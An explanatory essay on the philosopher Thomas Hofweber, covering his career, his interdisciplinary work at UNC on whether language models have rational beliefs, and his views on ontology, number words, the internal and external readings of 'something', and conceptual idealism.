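# Thomas Hofweber: from metaphysics to the rationality of language models

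## Who is Thomas Hofweber, and how did a metaphysician come to work with computer scientists?

Thomas Hofweber is a German-American philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). He has written two books on what exists and on how far reality depends on human minds. Since 2023 he has also worked with computer scientists on whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have beliefs that can be rational or irrational.

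Metaphysics is the part of philosophy concerned with the most general features of reality. A metaphysician might ask whether there would still be facts if there were no minds. Ontology is the part of metaphysics concerned with what exists. Ontologists argue about whether numbers exist, or whether the property of being red exists in addition to all the red things.

A proposition is what someone says or believes, the content of a that-clause. A German who says "Paris liegt in Frankreich" and an American who says "Paris is in France" use different sentences to express the same proposition, that Paris is in France. Philosophers usually treat belief as a relation between a thinker and a proposition, so anyone who asks whether a chatbot believes that Paris is in France needs an account of what it takes to stand in that relation.

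A language model is a machine learning system trained on a large body of text to predict how text continues. Given some opening words, it assigns a probability to each token (roughly, each word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Lyon" a low one. A chatbot writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) describes training as gradually adjusting the probabilities until they come as close as possible to the pattern in the training text. Truth plays no part in this description, which is one reason to doubt that such a system believes anything.

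### From Munich to Chapel Hill

Hofweber meant to study chemistry and mathematics at the University of Munich, but he took some philosophy classes on a whim and "got totally stuck", as McIntyre (2024) reports in *Questioning AI*, a profile for UNC's research office. Hofweber (2022), in *Curriculum Vitæ*, lists an MA in philosophy from Munich, completed in 1994, with minors in logic and mathematics. He then took his PhD at Stanford in 1999 with a dissertation called *Ontology and Objectivity*, which won the German Society for Analytic Philosophy's Wolfgang Stegmüller Prize the following year. His two supervisors, Solomon Feferman and John Perry, worked in quite different fields.

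Feferman was a mathematical logician, and much of his work was in proof theory, which treats proofs as mathematical objects and compares what different systems of axioms can prove. Roughly, one theory reduces to another if the second can prove everything of a certain kind that the first can. This appeals to philosophers who worry about whether numbers and sets exist. If a theory that posits infinite sets proves nothing about ordinary arithmetic that a more modest theory can't, then perhaps one can use the first theory without believing in everything it mentions. Hofweber gave a talk in Munich in 1997 on such reductions as a tool for nominalists, who deny that there are abstract objects such as numbers. He published an article on the subject in 2000 under the broader title "Proof-Theoretic Reduction as a Philosopher's Tool".

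Perry worked on language and mind. In one of his examples, a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that customer. He had believed all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only once he had a belief that he would express with the word "I". The example is a problem for the view that a belief is just a relation to a proposition, and it connects the study of words like "I" and "here" to the question of how beliefs explain what people do.

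Perry also co-founded Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI), which opened in 1983 and drew philosophers, linguists, computer scientists and psychologists from the university and nearby research laboratories. It gave philosophy students in the 1990s regular contact with people who studied meaning by other methods, and it had its own workshops and publishing house. Hofweber spoke at a CSLI workshop on logic, language and computation in May 1997. A year later he gave a talk in its cognitive science lunch series on compositional semantics, which derives the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words and how they fit together. His title referred to the "alleged explanatory role" of such theories. He also helped to organise a 1998 conference at Stanford on empty names, which are names like "Santa Claus" that stand for nothing. He and Anthony Everett edited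 the resulting book, which CSLI published in 2000.

He also encountered an older form of AI there. Much of the AI of the time worked with symbols and hand-written rules, and by McIntyre's account, Hofweber worked with the linguists and computer scientists to study how symbols such as words or mathematical notation come to have meaning. "This was the '90s", he said in 2023 in UNC's *Approaching artificial intelligence through an interdisciplinary lens*, adding that what people did with AI then was very different. According to the same article, he wanted to create a similar place in North Carolina for people with different training to talk about a shared problem, and it took him about twenty years to do so.

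In between he had an ordinary and successful career in philosophy. He was an assistant professor at the University of Michigan from 1999 to 2003, then moved to Chapel Hill, where he became an associate professor in 2007 and a full professor in 2012. According to his homepage, by autumn 2024 he also held a secondary post as professor of data science. He won two prizes, one from the American Philosophical Association, for an article on whether there are properties and propositions that no language can express. Oxford University Press then published his *Ontology and the Ambitions of Metaphysics* (2016), on the role of questions about existence in metaphysics, and *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), which defends a kind of idealism.

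Some of Hofweber's work from these years is closer to the later collaboration than his book titles suggest. Between 2014 and 2016 he published three articles on infinitesimal probabilities, one of them with the mathematician Ralf Schindler. They deal with what probability to give an outcome that is possible but is one of infinitely many, such as a dart landing on one exact point. The standard theory gives it zero, the same as an impossible outcome. The alternative is an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. So he knew the mathematics of probability, and had written with a mathematician, well before he asked how strongly a language model believes something. But his CV of October 2022 lists no publications on AI.

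### The course, the discussion group and the grant

Hofweber first took up AI in his teaching. In spring 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, he began teaching an undergraduate course called "AI and the Future of Humanity". He taught it again that autumn and in 2021, and by spring 2024 it was a large lecture course. The syllabus, as McIntyre describes it, includes questions about the future, such as whether AI could wipe out humanity and how it will affect work. It also includes old metaphysical questions with new examples, such as whether a virtual reality is an illusion or another kind of reality, and whether a computer could be conscious. In autumn 2024 he added a graduate seminar on philosophical questions about AI.

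Hofweber had noticed that several departments at UNC were having the same conversation about language models separately, and in spring 2023 he became director of a new group where they could meet, the AI Project. The philosophy department hosts it and runs it with computer science, linguistics and the university's Parr Center for Ethics. Its stated subject is the "philosophical foundations and significance" of AI and of virtual worlds. The first events took place in February 2023. A year later the group was meeting twice a month to discuss recent research, and Hofweber was also arranging a series of online events each semester on a theme such as explainability, the problem of explaining why a model gave a particular answer in terms a person can follow.

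Hofweber described the reasoning behind UNC's AI Project as a division of labour. Computer scientists train the models, he told UNC in 2023, but "they don't spend years debating precisely how language works", which is a job for linguists. The computer scientists were meant to contribute in return, and the project's membership made that possible. Its list of *Faculty affiliates* includes Mohit Bansal, who directs the university's research group on natural language processing, and two of his doctoral students, Peter Hase and Xiang Zhou. All three later wrote papers with Hofweber.

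Hase seems to have been the member most eager to learn from the philosophers. He worked on interpretability, the study of how machine learning models reach their decisions. He told UNC in 2023 that computer scientists "sometimes use certain terminology loosely or misuse it", and that it would be good to get out of their bubble. The article's example is a researcher who gives a chatbot a human name or gender and unintentionally suggests that it has a kind of independence nobody has argued for. By early 2024 Hase was telling McIntyre that the discussions had changed how he thought about his research. He finished his doctorate later that year.

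"Belief" is another such word, and Hase and Bansal had already dealt with it in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), written with Kozareva and other colleagues from UNC and Meta. They took their notion of belief from philosophers, beginning with Daniel Dennett's remark that one might as well call a raccoon's inner state a belief, since replacing the word with a technical term would not change the logic of predicting the animal. They also used a list by the philosophers Newen and Starzak of what to expect from a believer, including sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency. These are matters of degree, and the team warned against a standard so strict that ordinary people would fail it.

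They then turned the list into tests. One reworded a question and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Another used claims that follow from each other. For example, a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain. A third kind of test used what computer scientists call model editing. The researchers altered the model to change its answer to one question, then checked whether the answers that should follow also changed, and whether related answers that shouldn't change, such as whether a viper is venomous, stayed the same.

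The models were small, with about 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and they did poorly. They scored under 70 percent for consistency across rewordings, and their results on claims that follow from each other were mixed. Hase and colleagues also drew what they called belief graphs by changing one answer at a time and recording which others changed. Many of the links made no sense, and a few answers influenced a large share of the others. Editing could correct single mistakes, but every method did much worse when it had to make several corrections in a row. A training procedure the team designed reduced this decline. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent".

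We can learn little from those numbers about today's far larger models, but the tests also have a problem that does not depend on size. The paper counts consistency as a sign that a model has beliefs. But people contradict themselves too, and we call them irrational rather than conclude that they believe nothing. So a model that gives inconsistent answers may have no beliefs on the matter, or it may have beliefs and hold them irrationally, and we cannot determine which from a consistency score. To make progress, we need an account of what belief is and of when the demands of rationality apply to a believer, both of which philosophers have long debated.

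Hofweber and Bansal received a seed grant from the UNC School of Data Science and Society in June 2023, four months after the AI Project's first events. Their project, "Rationality and representation in language models", was about whether AI systems based on language models are rational agents. The seed grants, the school's first, were small awards meant to start new collaborations, and every proposal had to bring together researchers from different departments, schools or centres. The school funded six of the more than 40 proposals it received.

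The proposal was to build a new pre-trained model rather than question an existing one. A pre-trained model has only learned to predict text, without further training on, say, human ratings of its answers. Existing models learn from internet text, which is full of contradictions, so, as McIntyre explains, one should expect them to pick up contradictory beliefs. If such a model contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly or reproducing its sources faithfully. Researchers who write the training text themselves know how much contradiction it contains and can compare that with the model's output.

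Two joint papers appeared in June 2024. In one, Hofweber and colleagues asked whether the norms of rationality apply to language models at all. In the other, *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch, much as the grant proposal had described, and tested how well it adjusted its other beliefs when they gave it a new fact. Hase and Bansal had their question by 2021 and Hofweber had been teaching the subject since 2019, so not all of this came from the discussion group. The group gave them a regular occasion to meet, and the grant then gave them a reason to write something together.

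### Views on AI and other projects

Most of what Hofweber has told the press about AI comes from the interview with McIntyre, which UNC published in February 2024. In March 2026 the university ran a shorter version, retitled *Artificial intelligence ethics concern philosopher*, with the same quotations, so the views in it date from two years earlier.

Hofweber's worries about the social effects of AI were widely shared. He named job losses and bias as problems that need addressing, and he was especially concerned about algorithms that make decisions about people, which can pick up prejudices from their training data. He also thought the technology was only at its beginning. Both versions of the article call it crucial to understand and control AI systems and to build in safety measures, though only the 2026 version attributes this view to Hofweber. The view fits his published work, in which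 he and his colleagues connect rationality to safety because we predict and explain each other's behaviour through beliefs and desires. If an AI system has no such states, we will have to predict its behaviour in some other way.

In the interviews, Hofweber takes no position on whether AI systems have moral status, meaning whether they matter morally for their own sake. He raised the topic with his students, along with the question of what we would owe to more advanced systems. In 2023 he told UNC that such debates are more than thought experiments, because thinking about AI can also teach us a good deal about how our own minds work.

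The same idea lies behind his remark to McIntyre that we might have "a truly alien form of intelligence" which we can study and understand. The models are alien in how they learn, which is from text rather than by moving through a physical and cultural world as humans do. If they nonetheless obey the norms that govern human thought, they are less alien than their origin suggests. Hofweber expects that if they don't, the contrast will help us see what is significant about being human. McIntyre reports that he was not scared by how little anyone knows about the inner workings of these systems, although he expected the matter to become more urgent.

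Hofweber has also written about more practical questions in AI. In July 2024 he and Rebecca Walker, a UNC philosopher who works on health care ethics and belongs to the AI Project, published an article on machine learning in healthcare, covering privacy, bias and the difficulty of interpreting what a model does. In October 2025 Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues argued in *The Black Tuesday Attack* that hostile actors could exploit financial forecasting models to crash a stock market, and called for urgent research on defences.

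Hofweber also has a project on human extinction, which his homepage lists separately from his work on AI. Most writing on extinction is about how likely it is or how to prevent it, whereas Hofweber asks what humanity should do to prepare for it. He gave a short public talk called "Facing the end of humanity" at UNC in August 2022. In autumn 2024 the project was still one of four on his list of current work, along with language models, the philosophy of logic and the approach to metaphysics he set out in his 2023 book.

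## What does Ontology and the Ambitions of Metaphysics argue?

In his first book, Hofweber (2016) asks what questions about existence are for and how anyone could answer them. He had worked out much of the central argument in earlier papers, and it begins with a piece of reasoning so short that it looks like a trick:

- Jupiter has four moons.
- So the number of moons of Jupiter is four.
- So there is a number which is the number of moons of Jupiter, namely four.
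- So there are numbers.

The example comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who used it in 1884, and philosophers still use it although Jupiter has many more moons than that. Hardly anyone without a philosophical theory to defend would object to any of the steps. Yet philosophers have argued for some two thousand years about whether there are numbers, which would presumably be objects outside space and time that have no effect on anything. Hofweber (2005) writes in *A Puzzle about Ontology* that "very hard" and "trivial" both seem to be good answers to the question of how hard it is to find out whether there are numbers.

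The existence of numbers even seems to follow from the meaning of the word "bachelor". There are just as many bachelors as unmarried men, so the number of bachelors is the number of unmarried men, so there is a number. The existence of properties seems to follow just as easily. Fido is a dog, so Fido has the property of being a dog, so there are properties.

Anyone who concludes that the question was trivial all along has to explain why it seemed so hard. Another option is to reject a step, as Hartry Field does. He denies that there are numbers, and holds that "Jupiter has four moons" implies the sentence about the number of moons only on the assumption that numbers exist. Hofweber accepts every step but denies that the argument answers the philosophers' question. To defend this, he needs one account of how we get from "four moons" to "the number of moons", and another of how we get from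 there to "there is a number".

### Four moons and two bagels

Frege read "The number of moons of Jupiter is four" as an identity statement, like "The composer of *Tannhäuser* is Wagner", in which two expressions stand for the same object. On this reading, the sentence is about the number four, an object that "Jupiter has four moons" doesn't mention. It is then odd that people who have never thought about abstract objects find the two sentences obviously equivalent.

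Hofweber explains this with an example in which a visitor goes out for lunch and a friend later asks what he had. "I had two bagels" is a good answer. "The number of bagels I had is two" contains the same information but sounds wrong, because it emphasises how many he had when the friend wanted to know what he had. Linguists call this kind of emphasis focus. We often produce it by stressing a word, but sentence structure can do it too. "It is Johan who likes soccer" contains the same information as "Johan likes soccer", and nobody thinks it introduces a new object, but its structure makes it a good answer to "Who likes soccer?" and a bad one to "What does Johan like?".

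On this view, the sentence about the number of moons has the same function. Hofweber (2007), in *Innocent Statements and Their Metaphysically Loaded Counterparts*, argues that "four" is still the same word as in "four moons", moved to a position where it stands out. It looks like a name there but doesn't function as one. He says ordinary identity statements have no such built-in focus, so Frege's reading doesn't explain why the bagel sentence is odd.

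This evidence is open to dispute. "The composer of *Tannhäuser* is Wagner" is also a strange reply to someone who asks what Wagner composed, unless the speaker stresses "*Tannhäuser*". Hofweber needs the bagel sentence to sound odd wherever the stress falls, and people may disagree about whether it does.

### Two readings of "something"

If "four" names nothing in that sentence, Hofweber has to explain why it still follows that there is a number. His answer is that words like "something" and "someone" are used in two ways in everyday speech, and he thinks we can see this without considering metaphysics.

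Suppose you are writing a psychological profile of Fred and learn that he admires Sherlock Holmes. By the next day you have forgotten who it was and remember only that many detectives admire him too. You can still say "There is someone Fred admires very much, and many detectives admire him too". This is true and useful even though Holmes doesn't exist. "Someone" just stands in for the name you forgot. But when you say "Something fell on my head", you are normally making a claim about the world, which is true only if an object fell on your head.

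Hofweber calls these the internal and the external reading. They differ in their truth conditions, that is, in what it takes for a sentence to be true:

- **External:** "Something is F" is true if and only if at least one of the things that exist is F.
- **Internal:** "Something is F" is true if and only if F(t₁) or F(t₂) or F(t₃) or …, where t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on are all the terms in the speaker's own language that can fill the gap.

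The list of alternatives is infinite, although the sentence is short. On the internal reading, "F(t)" always implies "Something is F", whether or not the term t refers to anything, because "F(t)" is one of the alternatives. For "everything", we replace each "or" with "and". "Everything exists" is true on the external reading, since all the things there are exist, but false on the internal reading, because one of its instances, "Santa exists", is false.

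The two readings of "something" would always make the same sentences true in a language where every term stood for a thing and every thing had a term. But English has some terms that stand for nothing and lacks terms for some things. Hofweber compares "something" with "get", which has different but related meanings in "get home" and "get a beer". He insists that neither reading is the strict or the philosophical one.

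So the moons argument is trivially valid if we read its conclusion internally. "There are numbers" then follows from "The number of moons of Jupiter is four" just as "There is someone Fred admires" follows from "Fred admires Sherlock Holmes". But philosophers wanted to know whether numbers are among the things that exist, and this external question is still open.

The terms "internal" and "external" come from Rudolf Carnap, who thought that "Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer within the language of arithmetic and no meaning when philosophers try to ask it from outside that language. W. V. Quine replied that we are committed to whatever must exist for our best scientific theories to be true. Hofweber agrees with Carnap that there are two questions and with Quine that ontology makes sense, but he bases both views on a claim about English that neither of them made.

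In *Ambitious, Yet Modest, Metaphysics*, Hofweber (2008) discusses what he considers the best objection to his view of propositions, which arises because the internal reading depends on the speaker's language. An example is the sentence "Every proposition is expressible in present-day English". If "every" only generalises over instances that we can state in English, none of them will be false, so the sentence seems to be true, even though there are surely things that English can't yet express.

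Hofweber replies that what we express with words like "I" and "this" depends on the situation, and that the internal reading has to take such words into account. "Expressible" could mean expressible without them, expressible with them by actual speakers in their actual situations, or expressible with them in any situation. He argues that the sentence is true only in the last sense. This sense allows real limits to what English speakers can say, but it doesn't obviously allow for facts that no human could state in any circumstances. Matti Eklund and Gabriel Uzquiano both took up this issue, which matters most for his idealism, when they discussed the book, and Hofweber (2018) answered them jointly in *Replies to Eklund and Uzquiano*.

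### Arithmetic without numbers

Mathematicians say that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there are infinitely many primes, and an account on which numbers don't exist must explain how these claims can be true. In *Number Determiners, Numbers, and Arithmetic*, Hofweber (2005) approaches this problem through another of Frege's observations, that "four" appears like an adjective in "four moons" and like a name in "The number of moons is four". Other words can't play both roles. We can't replace "four" in "Jupiter has four moons" with "the number of moons of Jupiter", even though the two expressions supposedly name the same thing.

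Hofweber thinks that number words are fundamentally determiners, words such as "some", "many" and "most" that combine with a noun. In the standard theory of their meaning, a determiner's semantic value is a function. In "some moons orbit Jupiter", the function takes the property expressed by "moons" and the property expressed by "orbit Jupiter" and gives the value true or false. If *e* is the type of objects and *t* the type of truth values, a property has the type (*e*, *t*) and a determiner has the type ((*e*, *t*), ((*e*, *t*), *t*)). But nobody who says "some moons" is referring to a function. "Some" has a semantic value but refers to nothing, and the same is true of "four" in "four moons".

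Determiners can also appear without a noun, as in "Some are more than none" and "Two and two are four". The second sentence means that two Xs and two more Xs are four Xs, whatever the Xs may be. Since it contains no names, its truth doesn't depend on whether any particular object exists.

But people also say "Two and two *is* four", as if they were identifying one object with another. When Hofweber informally asked mathematically competent people to read "2 + 2 = 4" aloud, he got both versions. He explains this by how children learn arithmetic. A teacher puts three marbles on the floor, adds two more, asks how many there are, and writes "3 + 2 = 5" on the board. At this stage the equation just records something about collections. As the sums get harder, the child struggles, because human minds are good at reasoning about objects and bad at reasoning with long combinations of determiners.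 So the child begins to represent the numbers in the form we use for objects.

In the notation above, each number word drops from the type of determiners to the type *e*. "And", which combined two determiners into a determiner, now combines two objects into an object. Hofweber calls this change cognitive type coercion. It alters the form of the thought to make the calculation easier but keeps the content the same. An adult who thinks that two and two is four is still thinking that two Xs and two more are four Xs.

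Statements such as "There is a number between 6 and 8" get the internal reading. This one is true because "7 is between 6 and 8" is true. The method suits arithmetic because every natural number has a numeral, so the list of instances includes them all. Hofweber regards the result as a form of logicism, the view that arithmetic is part of logic, and describes the book's account as rationalist. On this account, the truths of arithmetic are necessary and objective, and would hold even if nothing existed.

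Earlier attempts to base arithmetic on number words as adjectives failed at this point. They translated "5 + 7 = 12" roughly as "If exactly five things are F, exactly seven are G and nothing is both, then exactly twelve are F or G". If the universe contained only four objects, there would never be five Fs, so the "if" part would always be false and logicians would count the whole conditional as true. The translation of "5 + 7 = 10" would be true for the same reason. Hofweber accepts that the translation therefore fails but denies that the problem affects his own view. He points out that there are no unicorns, yet it is still false that five unicorns and seven more are ten unicorns. He relies here on ordinary judgements about English sentences. These judgements are hard to dispute, but a full theory of what makes the sentences true would be better.

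The story about children is an empirical claim, as Hofweber stresses, so it could turn out to be wrong. He draws on research into how children learn mathematics, but he cites no experiment that tests whether their thoughts change form in this way. His list of what children have to learn also starts with reciting "one, two, three, four", where the words don't modify any noun. This doesn't refute him, but it raises some doubt about whether the determiner comes first.

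In *Resolving Frege's Other Puzzle* (2021), Eric Snyder, Richard Samuels and Stewart Shapiro take up the linguistic side of the dispute and defend a solution that uses semantic type-shifting, in which a word's type varies with the sentence. Linguists already use this idea for "and", which joins sentences in "John sang and Mary danced" and names in "John and Mary danced together". If number words work this way, "four" can be a real modifier in one sentence and a real name in another, and we don't need to explain away its use as a name.

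Hofweber had considered this kind of solution in 2005 and called it the second-best attempt at the puzzle. He objected that the usual rules, when extended to number words, predict readings of sentences that English speakers don't have. He answered the three critics in 2023. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he accuses them of confusing semantic value with semantic function. For example, "some" can have a function as its value without naming that function. Similarly, a theory can assign an object to "four" without showing that speakers use "four" to refer to it. This is a fair point against a quick argument from semantics to the existence of numbers, but it doesn't show that speakers *never* refer to numbers. To show that, Hofweber still depends on his own explanation of why number words look like names.

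### What exists, then?

Hofweber's view of arithmetic, which he calls internalism, is that in ordinary talk about numbers, the number words don't refer and "something" has its internal reading. On this view, no theorem of arithmetic implies an answer to the external question of whether there are numbers. But he thinks internalism itself lets us conclude that, in the external sense, there are no numbers.

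The argument starts from the principle that if Fred exists, then "Fred" refers to Fred. So if "Fred" doesn't refer to Fred, Fred doesn't exist. A name like "Sherlock" may fail to refer because there is nothing for it to pick out, whereas a word like "very" fails to refer because it was never meant to pick anything out. If number words aren't meant to pick anything out either, then nothing is the number four, no matter what the world contains.

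This argument is quick, and one can doubt that a principle about names applies to a word that Hofweber has just argued is not a name. He makes a better case in the 2005 paper. For an object to be the property of being a dog, he argues, it would have to be what "the property of being a dog" stands for, and on his view that phrase doesn't stand for anything. He admits that one could instead use "property" for whatever plays a certain role in a metaphysical theory, and his argument doesn't rule out such entities.

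For this reason he calls his position a *restricted* nominalism. An unrestricted nominalist denies that there are any abstract objects. Hofweber claims only that numbers, properties and propositions, as we ordinarily talk about them, don't exist, and there could still be abstract objects of other kinds. Fido is still a dog on this view, but the view removes one common reason for raising the problem of universals, which asks how a single property can belong to many things. Some argue that because Fido and Fifi have something in common, there must be an entity that they share, and that we should investigate what it is. Hofweber agrees that they have something in common, namely being a dog, but only on the internal reading, which doesn't imply that there is a shared entity.

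Hofweber gives a different account of ordinary objects such as tables and dogs. We use the name "Fido" to refer to an animal, and when we say that something is in the kitchen, we normally mean an object in the world. So if some of what we say about such things is true, they exist. Some metaphysicians deny that there are tables and accept only particles arranged in the shape of a table, which would look the same to us. Hofweber defends what he calls an empiricist picture, on which perception is evidence for ordinary objects, and whether they exist isn't for philosophers to settle by reasoning alone.

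### Against esoteric metaphysics

Hofweber wants metaphysics to be both modest and ambitious. It shouldn't overrule the sciences, and he cites David Lewis's picture of a philosopher telling the mathematics department to give up numbers. But metaphysics also needs questions of its own, and mathematicians seem to have already answered "Are there numbers?" He distinguishes an internal from an external reading of the question and argues that mathematicians have answered it only on the internal one.

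Other philosophers find a subject for metaphysics by changing the question. Jonathan Schaffer thinks it is trivial to say what exists and that we should ask what is *prior* or most fundamental. His answer is the cosmos as a whole. Kit Fine asks what is real, and what is grounded in what is real. Both accept that we may not be able to define these notions in ordinary terms. Hofweber calls such metaphysics esoteric, because one has to be a metaphysician already to understand its questions. He does not object to technical terms in the answer to an ordinary question. Mathematics is not esoteric in his sense, since mathematicians can define almost all their terms from notions everybody has.

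His main argument is that the usual examples of metaphysical priority involve some more ordinary kind of priority. Mass and volume seem more basic than density because we define density in terms of them. Prime numbers are more basic than even numbers in the sense that we can multiply primes to get the other whole numbers above 1, but no one concludes that ultimately there are only primes. He also invents an absurd view, "priority aquaism", on which everything is ultimately water. Its defender admits that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen but replies that these are only *physically* more basic. As long as nobody says what metaphysical priority is, it is hard to know what would count against such a view.

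Schaffer defends the metaphysical notion of being "more basic" on the grounds that it goes back to Aristotle, that it is useful, and that metaphysicians need it even though nobody can analyse it. Hofweber replies that its usefulness to metaphysicians is irrelevant to whether they have a legitimate subject to pursue. That is reasonable, but his examples show only that "more basic" has many meanings, not that none of them is metaphysical. His argument therefore works better as a demand for an explanation than as a refutation.

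### The disagreement with Thomasson

Amie Thomasson, whose *Ontology Made Easy* came out in 2015, agrees with Hofweber that the moons argument is valid but draws the opposite conclusion, that such easy arguments settle what exists. In her view, anyone who knows how to use the word "number" can infer "There are numbers" from "Jupiter has four moons", and metaphysicians have no harder question left to answer. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Logic and Ontology*, Hofweber counts her among the philosophers who preserve much of the spirit of Carnap's approach.

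Thomasson's view is simpler, because she doesn't need a second reading of "something" or an account of how children come to treat determiners as names. But she has to persuade people that their sense of a deeper question is a mistake, whereas Hofweber can say that they have noticed a real difference in meaning. His view depends on the linguistics. If "something" had only the external reading, anyone who accepted the moons argument would have to accept that numbers exist, and Hofweber would have no answer to Thomasson.

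## In what sense does Hofweber think reality depends on human minds?

Hofweber also applies the distinction between internal and external readings to talk about facts, and from this he concludes that human minds in particular have a central place in reality. He first defended this view at length in a 2019 article in the journal *Mind*, and then in a 2023 book, both titled *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*.

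### Things and facts

Hofweber (2018), in *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism*, distinguishes two meanings of "reality". It can mean the totality of things, including planets, dogs and dinosaurs, or the totality of facts, such as that grass is green and that dinosaurs died out. He holds that the totality of things is independent of us but the totality of facts is not.

Most idealists have made stronger claims about things. Some say that minds produce matter, others that minds determine which portions of matter count as objects. Dinosaurs are a problem for both views, because they lived before there were any humans to produce them or mark them off from their surroundings. We know that there *were* dinosaurs, so an idealist can't just say that there would have been dinosaurs if we had been around. Hofweber therefore requires an idealist to respect what we already know, state explicitly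 how reality depends on minds, and argue that it does.

To meet the first requirement, he distinguishes two ways in which facts could depend on us. Facts are *truth-dependent* on us if what we do settles which facts obtain. Some facts are, such as the fact that Greece has an economic crisis, but most aren't. Facts are *range-dependent* on us if the range of facts that could obtain matches the range we could in principle represent. Conceptual idealism is the claim that facts in general are range-dependent on us. This is why he writes in his abstract for the book that our minds "constrain, but do not construct" the totality of facts.

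The rules of chess similarly limit which positions can arise in a game without deciding which ones do. The analogy is imperfect, because different rules would make other positions possible, while Hofweber denies that different minds would mean different facts. If humans had been simpler, he says, we might have been able to represent fewer facts, but there wouldn't have been fewer facts. His view is therefore compatible with dinosaurs having existed before humans. It also makes "dependence" a strange word for the relation he describes, and he accepts that this is not the kind of dependence philosophers usually discuss.

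### The argument against ineffable facts

Hofweber defends conceptual idealism by arguing that there are no ineffable facts, meaning facts that we couldn't represent in thought or language even in principle. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2017), he distinguishes these from facts that are out of reach for more ordinary reasons. Nobody could state the distance between every pair of grains of sand on Earth, but only because it would take longer than a lifetime. Nobody can find out whether the number of grains was odd or even on a certain day in 1923, but we can easily think that it was odd.

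An ineffable fact would be beyond a mind like ours even with unlimited time and memory, and aliens who understood it couldn't explain it to us. So a fact isn't ineffable just because we lack a name for an object, since the aliens could teach us theirs. We typically represent a fact by ascribing a property to an object, as in "Grass is green". Perhaps some facts can only be represented with a completely different structure, and they might be ineffable if our thoughts can't have that structure.

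It would be no surprise if there were such facts. Our minds evolved in one particular environment, as Hofweber (2021) notes, so we can expect them to be good at representing the facts we commonly face, but other parts of reality may be very different. If we could nonetheless represent everything, that would look like an extraordinary piece of luck. Hofweber argues that luck has nothing to do with it:

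1. That-clauses, such as "that grass is green", don't refer to objects.
2. So when we talk about "every fact" or "some fact", we use the internal reading.
3. So "We can represent every fact" is equivalent to a conjunction of all the instances "If it is a fact that p, then we can represent that p", where p is any sentence of our own language.
4. Every instance is true, because a sentence of our own language already represents whatever it says.
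5. So no fact is ineffable for us.
6. Since this follows from what we mean by "every fact", the match is no accident, and thought and reality are in harmony.

The full version allows p to contain words like "this" and "it", which can stand for any object. In symbols, the third step then becomes "for all objects x₁, x₂, …, ⋀(if it is a fact that p[x₁, x₂, …], then we can represent that p[x₁, x₂, …])", where ⋀ joins all the instances with "and".

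Hofweber's evidence for the first step includes a contrast between two fears. Someone who fears that his mother will reject him is afraid of something his mother might do. Someone who fears *the proposition* that his mother will reject him has what Hofweber calls "proposition phobia". This difference would be hard to explain if the that-clause simply named the proposition. The evidence against the first step is that anyone who fears that his mother will reject him fears *something*, which suggests that there is a thing he fears. On the internal reading of "something", the inference from fearing that she will reject him to fearing something is valid even if there is no such thing.

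Hofweber admits that his argument may look like "a cheap trick", since it is about language and its conclusion is about the world. He answers that facts, like numbers, aren't among the things that exist, because the words for them don't refer to anything. If facts were a separate collection of objects, we would need to explain how our minds came to match them, but on his view there is no such collection.

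The argument depends mostly on the move from the first step to the second. Trueman (2020), in *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, agrees that that-clauses don't refer but denies that we must therefore use the internal reading. He prefers higher-order quantification, which generalises over whole sentences rather than names. "There is something that Sharon and Daniel both believe" becomes ∃p(Sharon believes that p and Daniel believes that p). In words, there is some way that they both believe the world to be. These ways for the world to be aren't objects, so Trueman can accept Hofweber's first step. But nothing restricts them to what English can express, so there may be some that we can't represent.

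Hofweber had discussed this option in 2018, in a symposium on his first book in the journal *Analysis*. By Trueman's account, Hofweber granted in *Replies to Eklund and Uzquiano* that higher-order quantification makes sense but denied that English works this way. "Something is annoying Simon" follows from both "Daniel is annoying Simon" and "That he hasn't eaten yet is annoying Simon". On the higher-order view it must have a different meaning in each case, whereas on the internal reading it has a single meaning that follows from both. The single meaning seems right, since we might say the sentence when we know only that one of the two is true.

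Trueman replies that this problem arises for anyone who denies that that-clauses refer. "Is annoying Simon" describes a person when the subject is Daniel, but on that view there is no object for it to describe when the subject is a that-clause. So the phrase seems to have two meanings, whichever way we read "something". Hofweber continued the dispute in "The Case Against Higher-Order Metaphysics" (2022), where, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that higher-order metaphysics misuses formal languages. If the linguistic evidence leaves both readings open, though, Trueman is better off, because he only needs an alternative to the internal reading, while Hofweber needs that reading to be the right one.

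### Squirrels, aliens and future physicists

Hofweber counts an argument from Thomas Nagel among the powerful reasons to believe in ineffable facts. The argument compares us to a squirrel, whose mind is too simple to grasp that there is an economic crisis in Greece. There could likewise be aliens or gods who grasp facts that our minds are too simple to grasp.

Hofweber replies that other creatures may be able to represent fewer facts than we can, but not more, because we can represent every fact. Aliens may still be better than us in many other ways. The same reply applies if we ask about alien sentences instead of facts. A sentence is a physical mark or sound, so the external reading applies to it. But when we ask whether the sentence expresses anything true, we are asking whether it expresses a fact, and the internal reading applies to that question. An alien sentence therefore expresses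 either something that we could express too, or nothing.

This is consistent, but it shouldn't persuade anyone who takes the squirrel example seriously. A creature with abilities between the squirrel's and ours might have a simple language in which "every fact" has the internal reading. It could follow the same six steps and wrongly conclude that our sentences about the Greek economy express nothing. Hofweber could answer that the creature's word "fact" means less than ours, so its conclusion is true in its own sense. But then a more capable creature might explain *our* conclusion the same way.

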